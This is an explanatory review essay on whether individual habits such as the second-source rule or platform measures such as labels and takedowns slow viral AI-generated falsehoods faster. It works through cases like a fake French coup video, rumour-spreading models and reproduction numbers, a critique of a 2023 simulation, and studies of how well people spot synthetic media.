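# Stopping viral AI-generated falsehoods: measures people carry out themselves and measures platforms impose

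## How a falsehood spreads and what it means to stop it faster

Synthetic media are images, video, audio or text made or substantially altered with AI. Some show events that never took place, and a few of those reach millions of people before anyone corrects them. People who receive such an item can slow its spread by waiting for a second source, not sharing it or correcting whoever sent it. These are individual-executed measures. The company that runs the service can slow its spread by deleting the post, labeling it or showing it to fewer users. These are platform-imposed measures. Mixed measures are those the company sets up and users carry out, such as a prompt to pause and think before sharing.

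It is an open question whether measures people carry out themselves work better than measures platforms impose. In *Why Rumors Spread Fast in Social Networks, and How to Stop It*, Zehmakan, Out and Hesamipour Khelejan (2023) concluded from simulations that measures individuals carry out generally outperform imposed ones. In *The Impact of Micro-level User Interventions on Macro-level Misinformation Spread*, Furutani, Shibahara and Akiyama (2026) fitted their simulation to measured behaviour and found that prompts, advance warnings and added context have only a limited effect on overall spread. Judging between these results requires knowing what the simulations count and what stopping a falsehood would have meant in an actual case.

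### The fake French coup of December 2025

On 9 December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a video to TikTok, and shortly afterwards to Facebook, in which AI-generated journalists reported a coup in France. He wanted advertising money and earned seven euros, according to the Agence France-Presse report *Burkinabe teen behind viral French ‘coup’ video has no regrets* (Arab News, 2025). On Sunday 14 December an African head of state wrote to President Emmanuel Macron to ask what was happening in France. Macron's staff asked Meta, which owns Facebook, to take the video down, but Meta refused, saying it broke none of its rules. Nordstrom (2025), writing for France 24, found the clip still online on the morning of Wednesday 17 December, with a small label warning that the footage might have been digitally created or altered, but it disappeared within hours.

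The teenager deleted the video himself, either after French journalists began contacting him, according to Agence France-Presse, or after Macron complained in public, according to Nichol's *African leader fooled by fake report of French ‘coup’*. Meta does not seem to have removed it. Reported view counts range from 12 million to more than 16 million. The takedown delay (the time from publication to removal, including any time before the post is reported) was about eight days. Five of those days had passed before Macron heard of the video.

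The label also did not state that the coup never happened. An AI label states how someone made the content, and synthetic footage can depict a real event. The Oversight Board's *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict* cites a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran that Israel's foreign minister shared in 2025. Forensic analysts later judged the video likely to be AI-generated, but an attack on the prison had taken place. A warning label, by contrast, states that the claim itself is false, disputed or misleading.

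### Cascades and the reproduction number

A cascade is the tree of reshares that grows from one original post. People who reshare the post directly form the first generation, those who reshare from them form the second, and so on. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new sharers that each sharer produces. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (Gleeson, Onaga and colleagues, 2020) reconstructs cascades from two collections of tweets and finds that R stayed roughly constant over many generations. It was 0.46 for tweets about Ireland's 2015 referendum on same-sex marriage and 0.90 for tweets with web links from October 2010.

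When R is below 1, each generation is on average smaller than the one before, and the expected number of sharers, counting the first, is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R).

When R, the average number of new sharers each sharer produces, is 0.46, a post averages about 1.9 sharers in total. When R is 0.90, it averages ten. These totals are rough for real tweets because Gleeson and colleagues' data contain no posts that nobody reshared, the link collection over-represents large cascades, and original posts drew more reshares than the later R would predict. Even when R is below 1, a very large cascade can occasionally occur, since one sharer with a huge following can produce thousands of new sharers at once.

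When R is above 1, early spread grows, and it goes on growing until the falsehood starts to run out of new people. The usual estimate of where it ends is the final-size equation,

z = 1 − exp(−Rz),

where z is the share of the population that the falsehood eventually reaches. Suppose that everyone it reaches passes it on to R people on average, picked at random. By the end, an average person has been on the receiving end Rz times. If those contacts fall at random, the chance of having received none is exp(−Rz), and that must equal the share who escaped, 1 − z. The equation applies to a large population and to a falsehood that has taken off; even with R above 1, many posts go nowhere because the first few people who see them happen not to share.

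In Gleeson and colleagues' model, R is the average number of followers a resharer has, multiplied by the chance that a given follower reshares in turn. That gives two handles. A platform that hides a post from part of its audience lowers the number who see it, and users who hesitate lower the chance that seeing leads to sharing. The arithmetic of R is the same in both cases. How much either achieves depends heavily on where R stood beforehand, as the formulas show for a measure that lowers R by a tenth:

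| R before | R after | Outcome before | Outcome after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.46 | 0.41 | 1.9 sharers | 1.7 sharers | 8% |
| 0.90 | 0.81 | 10 sharers | 5.3 sharers | 47% |
| 1.5 | 1.35 | 58% of population | 47% of population | 19% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 80% of population | 73% of population | 8% |
| 3 | 2.7 | 94% of population | 92% of population | 3% |

So the same change in behaviour can nearly halve one cascade and barely affect another. Furutani and colleagues found the same pattern on a real follower network of about 15,000 Twitter users, where more contagious falsehoods needed stronger measures for the same reduction. A single average is not enough for such a network because some users have far more connections than others, so the researchers replace R with the largest eigenvalue of a matrix that records who follows whom and how readily each user accepts falsehoods. The threshold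 is still 1.

The formulas count people who share a falsehood, but the press reported how many views the coup video received. Nobody can calculate R from those 12 million views, because one share may bring two views or two million, and a recommendation system can show a video to people whose contacts never shared it.

### Rumours that end without any countermeasure

In Daley and Kendall's 1965 model, a rumour dies out even though nobody opposes it. The model, which *Stochastic rumors on random trees* (2021) summarises, divides a population into ignorants, who have not heard the rumour; spreaders, who are telling it; and stiflers, who know it but have stopped telling it. Spreaders contact people at random. An ignorant who hears the rumour becomes a spreader, and a spreader who contacts somebody who already knows it loses interest and becomes a stifler. If two spreaders meet, both stop. Maki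 and Thompson simplified this in 1973 so that only the spreader who made the contact stops. Under either rule, about 20% of people never hear the rumour.

Duan and Ganesh (2020), in *The Proportion of the Population Never Hearing a Rumour*, put the Maki–Thompson figure at 0.203 and extended the model to more persistent spreaders, who give up only after k wasted contacts. The share y who never hear the rumour then satisfies

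(k + 1)(1 − y) = −log y.

With k = 1 and z = 1 − y, this is the final-size equation for R = 2, because by the end everyone who learned the rumour has made two contacts: one wasted and, on average, one successful. If spreaders stop after two wasted contacts instead of one, only 6% of people never hear the rumour, and if they stop after three, only 2% never hear it. The match with R = 2 holds only for the final size. At the start, almost everyone a spreader meets hasn't heard the rumour, so early spreaders make well over two contacts before they stop.

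People in these models stop spreading a rumour because others have already heard it, never because they doubt it. The models are a useful baseline because a falsehood that has stopped spreading may simply have reached everyone it was going to reach, in which case a measure introduced near the end did not cause the decline. The models apply less well to a social media feed. Someone who posts to several hundred followers does not find out which of them had already seen the item, so what ends the rumour in the models has a weaker effect there.

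### Sorting the measures

Zehmakan and colleagues divide countermeasures by who implements them. Centralized ones need a third party such as a government, while members of the network carry out decentralized ones themselves. Karami (2025), in *A dual typology of social media interventions and deterrence mechanisms against misinformation*, sorts platforms' measures by purpose and visibility to users into removal, reduction of reach, informing, and two kinds of combination. Neither scheme separates measures by when they can begin, which matters most for speed. Furutani and colleagues do. In their model, prompts and prebunking (teaching people about manipulation before they meet it) take effect before the spread starts, and labels and notes take effect at some later time T.

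Three questions together place most measures: who decides on the measure, who carries it out, and whether someone must first recognise the falsehood.

| Measure | Who decides | Who carries it out | Must someone recognise the falsehood first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-source rule: believe and share nothing until at least two contacts have passed it on | User | User | No |
| Correcting a contact | User | User | Yes |
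| Prompt before sharing | Platform | User | No |
| Community Note | Platform sets the rules, users approve the text | Users | Yes |
| Cap on forwarding | Platform | Platform | No |
| AI label | Platform | Platform, or the poster by disclosure | No |
| Warning label | Platform | Platform, often with fact-checkers | Yes |
| Limit on reach | Platform | Platform | Usually |
| Removal of a post as false | Platform | Platform | Yes |
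| Account ban | Platform | Platform | Not always |

The prompt and the Community Note are mixed measures because the first two questions have different answers, or one of them has a divided answer. The platform has to build a prompt, and the prompt has no effect if users click through it. X users write Community Notes to correct posts, but under a rule X chose, a note appears only after raters with differing views have found it helpful. AI labels can also be mixed. Meta told the Oversight Board that it could automatically attach its standard label only to still images; for video, it relied on the poster to disclose the use of AI.

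Even the second-source rule, which people carry out themselves, depends partly on someone to teach it. Zehmakan and colleagues suggest that educating members of the network would build such habits.

The third question involves a trade-off. A measure that needs no verdict on the content can be in place before the first share, but it also slows true news. Waiting for a verdict can leave true news alone if the verdict is right, but the measure can't take effect until the verdict arrives. Some measures fall between the two. For example, outside the United States, some of Meta's systems temporarily reduce a suspect post's reach while it awaits fact-checking.

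### Three meanings of "faster"

A claim that one measure works faster than another may refer to the time until the measure starts, the time until spread shrinks, or the share of total exposure that the measure prevents. One measure can be better than another by one of these criteria and worse by a different one.

Measuring only the time until a response starts can make a failed response look quick. On 15 June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of devastation in Haifa. Meta's software queued it for outside fact-checkers the same day, and six users reported it nine times. No fact-checker ever reviewed the video. Meta's staff did not look at it until the Oversight Board took up the case, and then decided too much time had passed for a label to be relevant. The post drew more than 700,000 views. It came down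 only after the Board's questions led Meta to investigate the page and disable three accounts behind it, for abuses other than the falsehood.

The time until spread shrinks is the time until each hour brings fewer new sharers than the hour before. People tend to picture this when they speak of stopping something, but it can mislead. A measure that lowers R from 2 to 1.5 shrinks the final audience from 80% of the population to 58%, but it also slows growth, so the peak may well come later than it would have without the measure. Friction is anything that makes sharing slower or more effortful without forbidding it. If it delays every share by an hour and deters none, R and the final audience size stay the same. The delay helps only if a correction or a removal arrives in the meantime.

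The share of total exposure prevented is the most informative of these quantities for comparing unlike measures, and it depends on how quickly exposure accumulates. In *The Half-Life of a Tweet*, Pfeffer, Matter and Sargsyan (2023) tracked individual tweets' impressions, the number of times Twitter showed them to users. Impressions per second peaked on average 72 seconds after posting. The median half-life, the time a tweet takes to collect half its impressions, was about 80 minutes, and about 95% of tweets gained no relevant number of impressions after 24 hours. Pfeffer and colleagues call the analysis preliminary, but it is consistent with an older estimate in *Deciding what to display* (2014) that half of all retweets occur within the first hour and the rest over as much as a month. Attention fell off less steeply for popular stories on Digg, a link-sharing site that ranked items by popularity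 as well as novelty, so Twitter's figures probably understate how long a post lasts on services that rank that way.

For a typical tweet, then, complete removal after 80 minutes prevents half the impressions, and removal after a day prevents almost none. A viral falsehood can keep drawing impressions for longer because each reshare exposes it to new people. The coup video was still alarming a head of state on its fifth day. How much a late measure can prevent again depends on R. If all resharing stops after the second generation, the expected number of sharers falls by 10% when R is 0.46 and by 73% when R is 0.90. While R is 2 and there are still plenty of new people to reach, each generation is about as large as all the earlier ones combined, so stopping one generation sooner halves the total.

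Exposure is still only a proxy for harm. After a small earthquake in northwest England in December 2025, a suspected AI-generated picture appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster. 1News reported in *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) that Network Rail, which runs the track, halted trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it carried out safety inspections, and that 32 services ran late. The delays happened because Network Rail saw the picture, so keeping it from most other viewers would not have prevented them.

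## The 2023 simulation that favoured measures people carry out themselves

In a simulation presented at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2023, Zehmakan and colleagues found that measures people carry out themselves generally worked better than imposed ones. They simulated a rumour spreading through maps of real social networks, tried six countermeasures one at a time, and recorded the share of users who had taken up the rumour by the end. The rumour could be any unverified claim, and the calculations don't depend on whether AI produced it.

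### How the rumour moves

As in Daley and Kendall's model, each person is uninformed, spreading the rumour, or finished with it. One randomly chosen person starts as a spreader. In every round, each spreader has some chance of convincing each uninformed contact, and those who are convinced start spreading in the next round. A spreader loses interest for good after k rounds, which Zehmakan and colleagues set at five.

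The chance of convincing a contact depends on trust, which the model takes from the overlap between two people's friends. The Jaccard index, a standard measure of overlap, divides what two sets have in common by everything the sets contain between them. For two linked people v and w, the version here is

S(v, w) = (friends they share + 2) / (everyone who is a friend of v, of w or of both).

The added 2 keeps the chance above zero for two friends who have no mutual friends. Suppose Amina and Ben are friends, each has ten friends, and they share four. Together they have 16 different friends, counting each other, so S = (4 + 2)/16 = 0.375.

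A spreader's interest then fades, so the chance of passing on the rumour halves each round, from S/2 in the first to S/32 in the fifth. Amina's chance of convincing Ben falls from 19% to about 1%, and her chance of convincing him at some point in the five rounds is 32%. That overall chance would be 9% if they shared no friends and 70%, the highest the model allows, if they had exactly the same friends.

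### Tight communities with many links between them

Under these rules, a rumour spreads widely only if the network has short paths between people and friends who share friends. Zehmakan and colleagues prove that neither property is enough alone. In a sparse network with links placed at random, a rumour could in principle reach anyone in a few steps, but friends rarely share friends, so most attempts to convince anyone fail. However large the network, there is a fixed chance that the first spreader convinces nobody. In a ring of small groups, where everyone in a group knows everyone else in it, the rumour fills a group quickly. But only one member of each group has links to the neighbouring groups, and that member shares almost no friends with the people there, so the rumour dies out after covering a small part of the ring.

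A rumour spreads fast when groups are close-knit and their members also have plenty of links to other groups. Members of a group convince one another, and the outside links give the rumour many chances to start again elsewhere. The number of rounds it needs to spread then grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a much larger network takes just a few more rounds.

In simulations with 16,000 people, whether a rumour spread depended greatly on how people were linked. In a random network, it failed to spread when people had about 32 contacts each but succeeded when they had about 500. In an artificial network of linked communities, it spread with only 19 contacts each. Real social networks fall somewhere between these designs but have enough features of both for the rumour to spread. In one run on a network of 4,039 Facebook users, almost 80% had taken it up by the time the run ended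 after 42 rounds.

Network structure may matter less than this suggests. In *Rumour Spreading In Community Based Networks*, Cui and O'Hare (2026) found that it had only a small effect in a different rumour model. Zehmakan and colleagues tie trust directly to shared friends, which is probably much of the reason their results depend on communities.

### Six countermeasures

Two of the simulated measures isolated users. One blocked the 5% of users with the most contacts and another 20% chosen at random, so that they could neither receive nor pass on the rumour. The other sorted users into communities. Once more than 5% of the whole network was spreading the rumour, it cut every link out of any community where more than 5% of members were spreading it, and restored the links when that share fell. This removed 20–30% of all links and slowed the rumour, but the rumour still reached a large part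 of the network. Blocking a quarter of all users was not much more effective.

The third measure is a warning flag. Zehmakan and colleagues have in mind automatic banners on posts that contain certain keywords. In the simulation, whenever somebody is about to accept the rumour, there is a 30% chance that they reject it instead and never spread it. The rumour still spread to a significant portion of users.

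A truth campaign starts with the best-connected person who is still uninformed, four rounds after the rumour begins. The truth spreads by the same rules as the rumour but is half as likely to convince someone, because true news tends to spread more slowly. It can reach only people who have not yet accepted the rumour. The campaign failed to stop the rumour, and starting it after only one round did not help enough to change that.

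Only the remaining two measures did well. In one, a random 10% of users are fact-checkers, who begin spreading the truth as soon as a spreader contacts them. They stay active for 20 rounds instead of five, act three times per round, and can change the minds of contacts who are already spreading the rumour. In the other, everyone follows the second-source rule. For this test, the rumour starts with two randomly chosen people because it could never spread from just one.

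Most of the outcomes appear only as curves, but there are figures for the variation between runs. On Facebook without any countermeasure, the standard deviation reached 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1, so single runs could differ greatly from the average. With fact-checkers it never exceeded 0.0004. With the second-source rule it was exactly zero on both Facebook and Twitter, presumably because the two starters never convinced anyone in any run.

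Zehmakan and colleagues then rated each measure on four criteria:

| Measure | Greatly reduces spread | Easy to apply | Leaves free expression alone | Not too intrusive | Members carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking users | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cutting links | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Warning flags | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Truth campaign | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly |
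| Fact-checkers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second-source rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the column on reducing spread is based on the simulations. The others are judgements, which Zehmakan and colleagues describe as relative and open to interpretation. Most measures are only partly easy to apply because somebody has to detect the rumour or know the whole network, but the second-source rule requires neither. Its rating for intrusiveness is harder to accept, because they define a measure as too intrusive if it demands fundamental changes in how information spreads. If people ignored everything they heard from only one friend, the way information spreads would change considerably.

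### Why a second source is hard to find

Zehmakan and colleagues also prove a result that supports the second-source rule (Theorem 4). In the artificial network of close-knit communities, the rumour starts with spreaders in two communities chosen at random. If everyone follows the rule, and nobody has too many links outside their own community, the chance that the rumour reaches a sizeable share of the population tends to zero as the network grows.

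The proof allows for the worst case, in which everybody in both starting communities takes up the rumour. An outsider has at most one contact in any given community, so to hear the rumour twice they need a contact in each of the two. If there are N communities and each person has links to d outside ones, the chance of that is

d(d − 1) / N(N − 1).

In a large enough network, this is so small that probably no one has a contact in both communities. The rumour then stays in the two communities where it began, which are a negligible part of the network.

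The network has to be very large for the theorem to apply. The artificial network in the countermeasure tests had 22,000 people and d = 12. If its communities had about 100 members, as the definition prescribes at that size, there were 220 of them, and the formula gives about 60 people with contacts in both starting communities. With d still at 12, the expected number drops below one only when the network has around ten million people. The theorem therefore can't be the main reason the rule worked so well in the simulation. A simpler reason is that the simulated rumour began with two individuals instead of two convinced communities, so even people in a starter's own community normally had just one contact who was spreading it.

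This is an easy test for the rule. If the rumour had begun with two members of the same close-knit group, everyone else in that group would immediately have had two possible sources. Zehmakan and colleagues do not report a test with starters placed close together, as they would be if someone posted a falsehood in a large group chat.

The proof applies equally to true news, because it doesn't assume the rumour is false. If two people in different parts of the network each see a bridge collapse, the rule stops their reports just as it would stop an invented one. Real events may often have several witnesses who know the same people, which would give true reports an advantage, but the simulation contains no true news, so it doesn't measure this advantage. In *Can We Stop Fake News?*, Gausen, Luk and Guo (2021) tested their countermeasures on a true story as well as a false one, and found that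 blocking users cut the average share of people spreading the true story by about a quarter. Without a similar figure for the second-source rule, its apparent success is hard to evaluate.

### Unequal settings

The simulation assumes that everyone obeys the second-source rule every time, while a flag changes the outcome in 30% of cases. If everyone heeded the flag, the rumour would stop at the first contact. Preventing 30% of would-be believers from accepting the rumour lowers its reproduction number R by roughly 30%, which is enough to stop it only if R was below about 1.4 beforehand. Zehmakan and colleagues did not test the rule with partial compliance, so it is unclear from the curves how much of the rule's lead comes from perfect compliance.

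The rule also requires people to hold off believing the rumour as well as sharing it, because in the model someone who has heard it once remains uninformed, exactly as if they had never heard it. Most people can choose to delay sharing, but it is much less clear that they have this control over what they believe.

The simulation's 30% setting may overstate how well flags work. Zehmakan and colleagues cite Gausen and colleagues for this measure, and Gausen's team based its version on an experiment in which accuracy prompts improved the quality of what people shared by 4.8%. The two percentages measure different things, but the 4.8% figure gives no reason to think that real flags work better than the simulated ones.

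If the published description is taken literally, the simulation also understates how well flags work. A person who rejects the rumour goes straight to the "finished" state, and the plots show the share of people in that state, so they combine people who never believed the rumour with those who believed it and lost interest. About three in ten of the people the flagged rumour reached would then be wrongly counted as having believed it. Correcting this would narrow the gap between flags and the second-source rule, but flags would still be less effective.

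The fact-checkers are stronger than their description first suggests, partly because they act three times per round. The truth has half the rumour's chance of convincing someone, so three attempts give a fact-checker about one and a half times the force of an ordinary spreader, and fact-checkers can also convert believers. Staying active for longer matters much less. If their interest halves each round like everybody else's, rounds 6 to 20 add only about 3% to their total effort. Fact-checkers are also numerous enough that most users know one. An average user in the Facebook network has 44 contacts, and if 10% of all users are fact-checkers, the chance that at least one of those contacts is a fact-checker is about 99%.

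The truth campaign, by contrast, has a single starting point, begins late, and can't convert anyone. Both measures spread the truth by word of mouth, but their settings differ in so many ways that the truth campaign's failure and the other measure's success provide very little evidence about whether a platform or its users should do the correcting. A platform that recruited 10% of its users and gave them the same powers would get the same curve.

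The 10% figure is compatible with a conference talk by Jee Young Lee on the 2025 Australian election, summarised by Bruns (2025) in *Assessing the Mis- and Disinformation Reported by Australians*, which reported that fewer than a third of voters actively check facts themselves. However, the simulated checkers verify the rumour as soon as they encounter it, always get it right, and then campaign against it. *Debunking Rumors in Networks*, by Merlino, Pin and Tabasso, instead assumes that checking takes effort, so people do it only when they have enough reason to. In its model, the rumour survives in the long run whenever the truth does. This much less hopeful result comes mainly from dropping the assumption that checking is effortless.

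Placing fact-checkers at random could err in the other direction. USC ISI (2026), a research institute at the University of Southern California, reported that people who pushed back against misinformation had more followers than those who spread it. If the same holds elsewhere, real people who correct falsehoods may reach more users than randomly placed fact-checkers, although the way the model treats popular accounts would keep most of that advantage from showing in its results.

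### Followers, feeds and hours

That treatment follows from the overlap formula. If a page has 100,000 followers and shares 50 contacts with each of them, S is at most 52/100,000 for any one follower, so the page convinces about 50 people in total over five rounds. An ordinary person in a group of 52 friends who all know one another would personally convince about 36. The model therefore almost rules out the very large cascades that such pages can start, so it probably understates how well it would work to block the best-connected users or to start a truth campaign from one of them.

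The simulated rumour also spreads only between contacts, with no recommendation system. Someone who followed the second-source rule strictly would ignore a fake in a recommended feed, because they hadn't heard it from any contact. A person applying the rule more loosely might count two recommended videos as two sources, and the simulation doesn't model that case.

The simulation runs in rounds that have no fixed length in hours. A spreader's interest halves each round, so one could set a round equal to the half-life of a typical tweet's impressions, about 80 minutes. Four rounds would then last a little over five hours, and the Facebook run of 42 rounds would last more than two days. Other conversions would be just as defensible, so although the simulation can rank measures by how many people end up with the rumour, it can't establish that a measure works sooner than a real takedown would.

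More generally, Zehmakan and colleagues chose the sharing rules without fitting them to the course of any actual rumour. They cite earlier findings that people with more friends in common communicate more, which supports using overlap but does not establish that an overlap of 0.375 means a 19% chance of belief in the first round. Gausen and colleagues tuned their model to the spread of particular stories on Twitter before adding countermeasures. In that model, warnings in advance, flags and blocking had fairly similar effects, reducing the average share of users spreading the false story by between 26% and 36%. *Digital cloning of online social networks* (2024), from the RAND Corporation, goes further in reproducing a real network. It describes a simulated copy built from the posting histories of more than ten thousand users. Posts that had circulated in the original network were released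 in the copy, and the distances they travelled in the two agreed reasonably well, a kind of check that the 2023 simulation has not passed.

### Later work and an opposite ranking

Two of the three authors returned to cutting links the same year in *Mitigating Misinformation Spreading in Social Networks Via Edge Blocking* (Zehmakan and Maurya, 2023). They proved that choosing the best links to cut is computationally hard, then tested a shortcut that cuts the links between communities before the rumour starts. On three Facebook networks, it contained the rumour better than ten other ways of choosing links in almost every case, especially when many links could be cut. They used the same overlap weights but gave each spreader only one round, so the results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. Still, the link-cutting that lost in the first simulation began only once 5% of the network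 was spreading the rumour, and it might have done better if it had started earlier.

*Rumors with Changing Credibility* (Out, Rivera and colleagues, 2023) examines what happens when belief in a rumour changes over time. In well-connected networks, the number of informed people grows very roughly by a factor of 1 + q(t) each round, where q(t) is the chance in that round that someone believes what they hear. If q stays at 1, the number doubles every round. If q starts at 1 and halves each round, the factors are 2, 1.5, 1.25 and so on, and their product never passes 4.8, so the rumour stops after about five people. In the earlier model, interest also halves each round, but each new believer starts with full interest, so the rumour can go on to reach most of the network. A correction that makes a claim less credible to everyone at once could therefore do far more to stop a rumour than individual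 spreaders losing interest. The paper does not use this result to rank countermeasures.

A separate simulation, in Riazi and Livan's *Who should fight the spread of fake news?* (2024), gave the opposite result. In it, 100 people try to work out which of four claims is true. At each step everyone receives a private clue that tends to favour the truth, updates their beliefs, and averages them with those of their contacts. Some people in the network push a falsehood, and Riazi and Livan counter them with either a central debunker, whom anyone may hear, or scattered individuals who always tell their contacts the truth. The central debunker improved the accuracy of people's beliefs more, although the difference was smaller in networks with a few very well-connected members. Removing the sources of the falsehood partway through returned accuracy to its normal level.

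This model is no closer to measured behaviour than the other one, and its outcome is a belief rather than a count of people who shared something. But the reversal is easy to explain, because the side with more reach won in both simulations. In this model, the central debunker can reach the whole network at every step, while scattered debunkers can reach only their contacts. Zehmakan and colleagues gave their truth campaign one starting point and their fact-checkers hundreds.

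The argument for the second-source rule is stronger than the argument for relying on individuals rather than platforms. A falsehood that starts in a few scattered places reaches very few people twice early on, so requiring two genuine sources can stop it without anyone having to decide it is false. This advantage is the same whoever enforces the rule. A platform could hide each reshared post until two of a user's contacts had passed it on, and the outcome in the simulation would be the same.

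## Rules and limits people set for themselves

People can follow the second-source rule, wait before sharing, look up an unfamiliar source or ask a chatbot whether a post is true without a platform's permission. The second-source rule and the personal delay don't interfere with free expression, as Zehmakan and colleagues point out. They also don't require anyone to recognise a falsehood, so both can work as soon as one starts to spread. Their effect depends on how many people adopt them and how often those people follow them.

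### Threshold spread

In the simplest models of contagion, each contact who passes on a claim has an independent chance β of persuading the recipient. With x such contacts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − β)^x, so a single contact can be enough. In threshold spread, also known as complex contagion, people act only after a minimum number of their contacts have acted, and the second-source rule sets that minimum at two.

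Damon Centola and Michael Macy showed in *Complex Contagions and the Weakness of Long Ties* (2007) that the same change to a network can speed up one kind of spread and stall the other. In a large circle where each person knows the two nearest people on either side, a rumour started by two neighbours can travel all the way round, because each new person hears it from two others. If some of these local links are replaced with links to strangers across the circle, a rumour that people pass on after hearing it once spreads faster, because each long link takes it somewhere new. But if people need to hear it from two contacts first, it can stall, because the stranger hears it from only one and the missing local links leave gaps.

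Centola tested this in 2010 with 1,528 members of an online health community. He assigned each member anonymous "health buddies" and emailed members whenever one of their buddies joined a particular forum. Where people's buddies were also each other's buddies, 54% joined, compared with 38% where he had assigned buddies at random, and joining spread about four times as fast. Many people joined after one email, though, so the experiment supports the idea that hearing from several contacts makes people more likely to join, but not that it is required. Joining a forum also takes more effort than resharing a post.

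In *Long ties accelerate noisy threshold-based contagions*, Eckles, Mossel and colleagues (2018) modeled people who usually wait to hear from more than one contact before acting, but occasionally act after hearing from only one. In a simulated network of 1,000 people, long links sped up the spread again once the chance of acting on a single contact exceeded 0.0074 per round. So people who follow the second-source rule but occasionally lapse lose some of the protection that comes from distant contacts rarely repeating one another.

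### When only some people follow the rule

If a share c of the population follows the second-source rule and almost nobody hears the falsehood twice early on, followers pass on nothing and the reproduction number falls from R to (1 − c)R. Growth stops when c exceeds 1 − 1/R, which is 33% of people when R is 1.5, 50% when R is 2 and 67% when R is 3.

If too few people follow the rule, the falsehood grows among everyone else until followers start hearing it a second time, and then they share it too. The final-size equation becomes

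z = 1 − exp(−Rz)(1 + cRz),

where z is the share of people who end up passing the falsehood on. People who ignore the rule escape only if they never hear the falsehood. Followers also escape if they hear it exactly once, which has probability Rz·exp(−Rz). Solving the equation gives these final shares:

| Share following the rule | R = 1.5 | R = 2 | R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 58% | 80% | 94% |
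| 25% | 24% | 62% | 88% |
| 40% | Does not take off | 44% | 84% |
| 60% | Does not take off | Does not take off | 76% |

If a quarter of the population waits for a second source, the final audience of a mildly contagious falsehood can fall by more than half. Even 60% compliance achieves little against a highly contagious one, because most people who follow the rule eventually hear the falsehood twice. The calculation assumes that people come into contact at random. In close-knit groups they hear from a second source sooner, so the rule would probably be less effective than these figures suggest.

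If everybody adopts the rule but breaks it four times in ten, a falsehood initially spreads as fast as if 60% of people followed the rule perfectly. Exceeding the compliance threshold also stops only falsehoods that start with few sharers. When R is 3 and 70% of people comply, a single post normally dies out, but the same equation implies that a falsehood could still take off if about one person in 600 shared it at the outset. Anyone who can fake second sources could exploit this.

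Waiting for a second source before sharing a report slows true news by the same factor as false news. If a true report has an R of 1.5 and a false one has an R of 3, then with half the population following this rule, the true report doesn't spread widely, while the false one still reaches 80%. Even if independent witnesses give true reports some advantage, someone who waits for a second source may pass on a flood warning too late.

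### Waiting and checking elsewhere

A personal delay reduces the final audience only if people lose interest or see a correction while they wait. On X, corrections seldom appear soon enough. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied posts that users had asked Grok, X's built-in chatbot, about. Among those that eventually received a Community Note rated helpful, the median wait for the note was 21 hours. In *Fact-check?*, Wack and Warren (2026) found that only 3.3% of 29,294 posts that users had asked Grok to verify displayed a note. Someone who waits an hour will therefore usually learn nothing new unless they use the time to check the post.

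Professional fact-checkers judge unfamiliar websites by lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what other sites say about it. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched 10 fact-checkers, 10 historians and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate such sites. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs, while many of the others stayed on the page and trusted its professional appearance. In a later trial with 499 high-school students, Wineburg and colleagues found that six 50-minute lessons improved students' judgements of online sources. The students knew they were supposed to evaluate the sources, so the trial doesn't show how often they would do so while scrolling.

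Lateral reading suits synthetic media because it doesn't depend on finding a flaw in the footage. Viewers of the fake French coup video could have looked for other coverage and found that French news organisations weren't reporting a coup. But searching can backfire when good coverage is scarce. In five experiments published in *Nature* in 2024, Aslett and colleagues found that encouraging people to search online about a false article made them more likely to believe it, by 19% in the first experiment. The effect was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites.

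### Spotting synthetic media by eye

People are poor at recognising current synthetic media by looking. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to sort difficult portrait images into real and AI-generated. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 36 videos. They recognised 79% of the clips AI had animated from a still image but only 43% of those it had generated from a text description.

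The results are similar for the kind of footage that might show a politician making an announcement. In *DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), an estimated 118 volunteers watched muted five-second clips of people speaking in public. They correctly identified 52.6% of the synthetic clips and 76.0% of the real ones. They did much better on two older collections of manipulated video, catching 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes.

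If everyone caught half the fakes and refused to share any clip they judged synthetic, and their mistakes were independent, R for fakes would fall by about half, but a quarter of real clips would also be blocked. In practice the benefit would be much smaller, because the volunteers were looking for fakes and most people scrolling through a feed are not. People's mistakes are also not independent, since Pavão found that some images consistently fooled people more than others did. The fakes that go viral are likely to be among the convincing ones.

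Training people to spot AI-generated faces helps in some cases. Dawel, George and colleagues (2026), in *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces*, taught 45 people to judge faces by overall impressions, such as symmetry and attractiveness, rather than by visual glitches. Everyone improved, and average accuracy nearly doubled. The faces came from StyleGAN, an image generator, so the training may not help with whole video scenes. *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a larger experiment with 184 people, found a gain of only 2.79 percentage points over an untrained group, and the trained people became worse at recognising real faces.

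The Australian National University reported in *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) that most people overrate their ability to spot AI-generated faces. The study had 125 participants, 36 of whom had exceptional face-recognition ability. Overconfident people have little reason to look for a second source.

### Filters for AI content

Some services let users choose to see less AI-generated media. Pinterest introduced such a setting for several categories of image in October 2025, and TikTok announced a similar control the following month. The user switches the filter on, but the platform has to identify the content, so the measure is partly the user's and partly the platform's.

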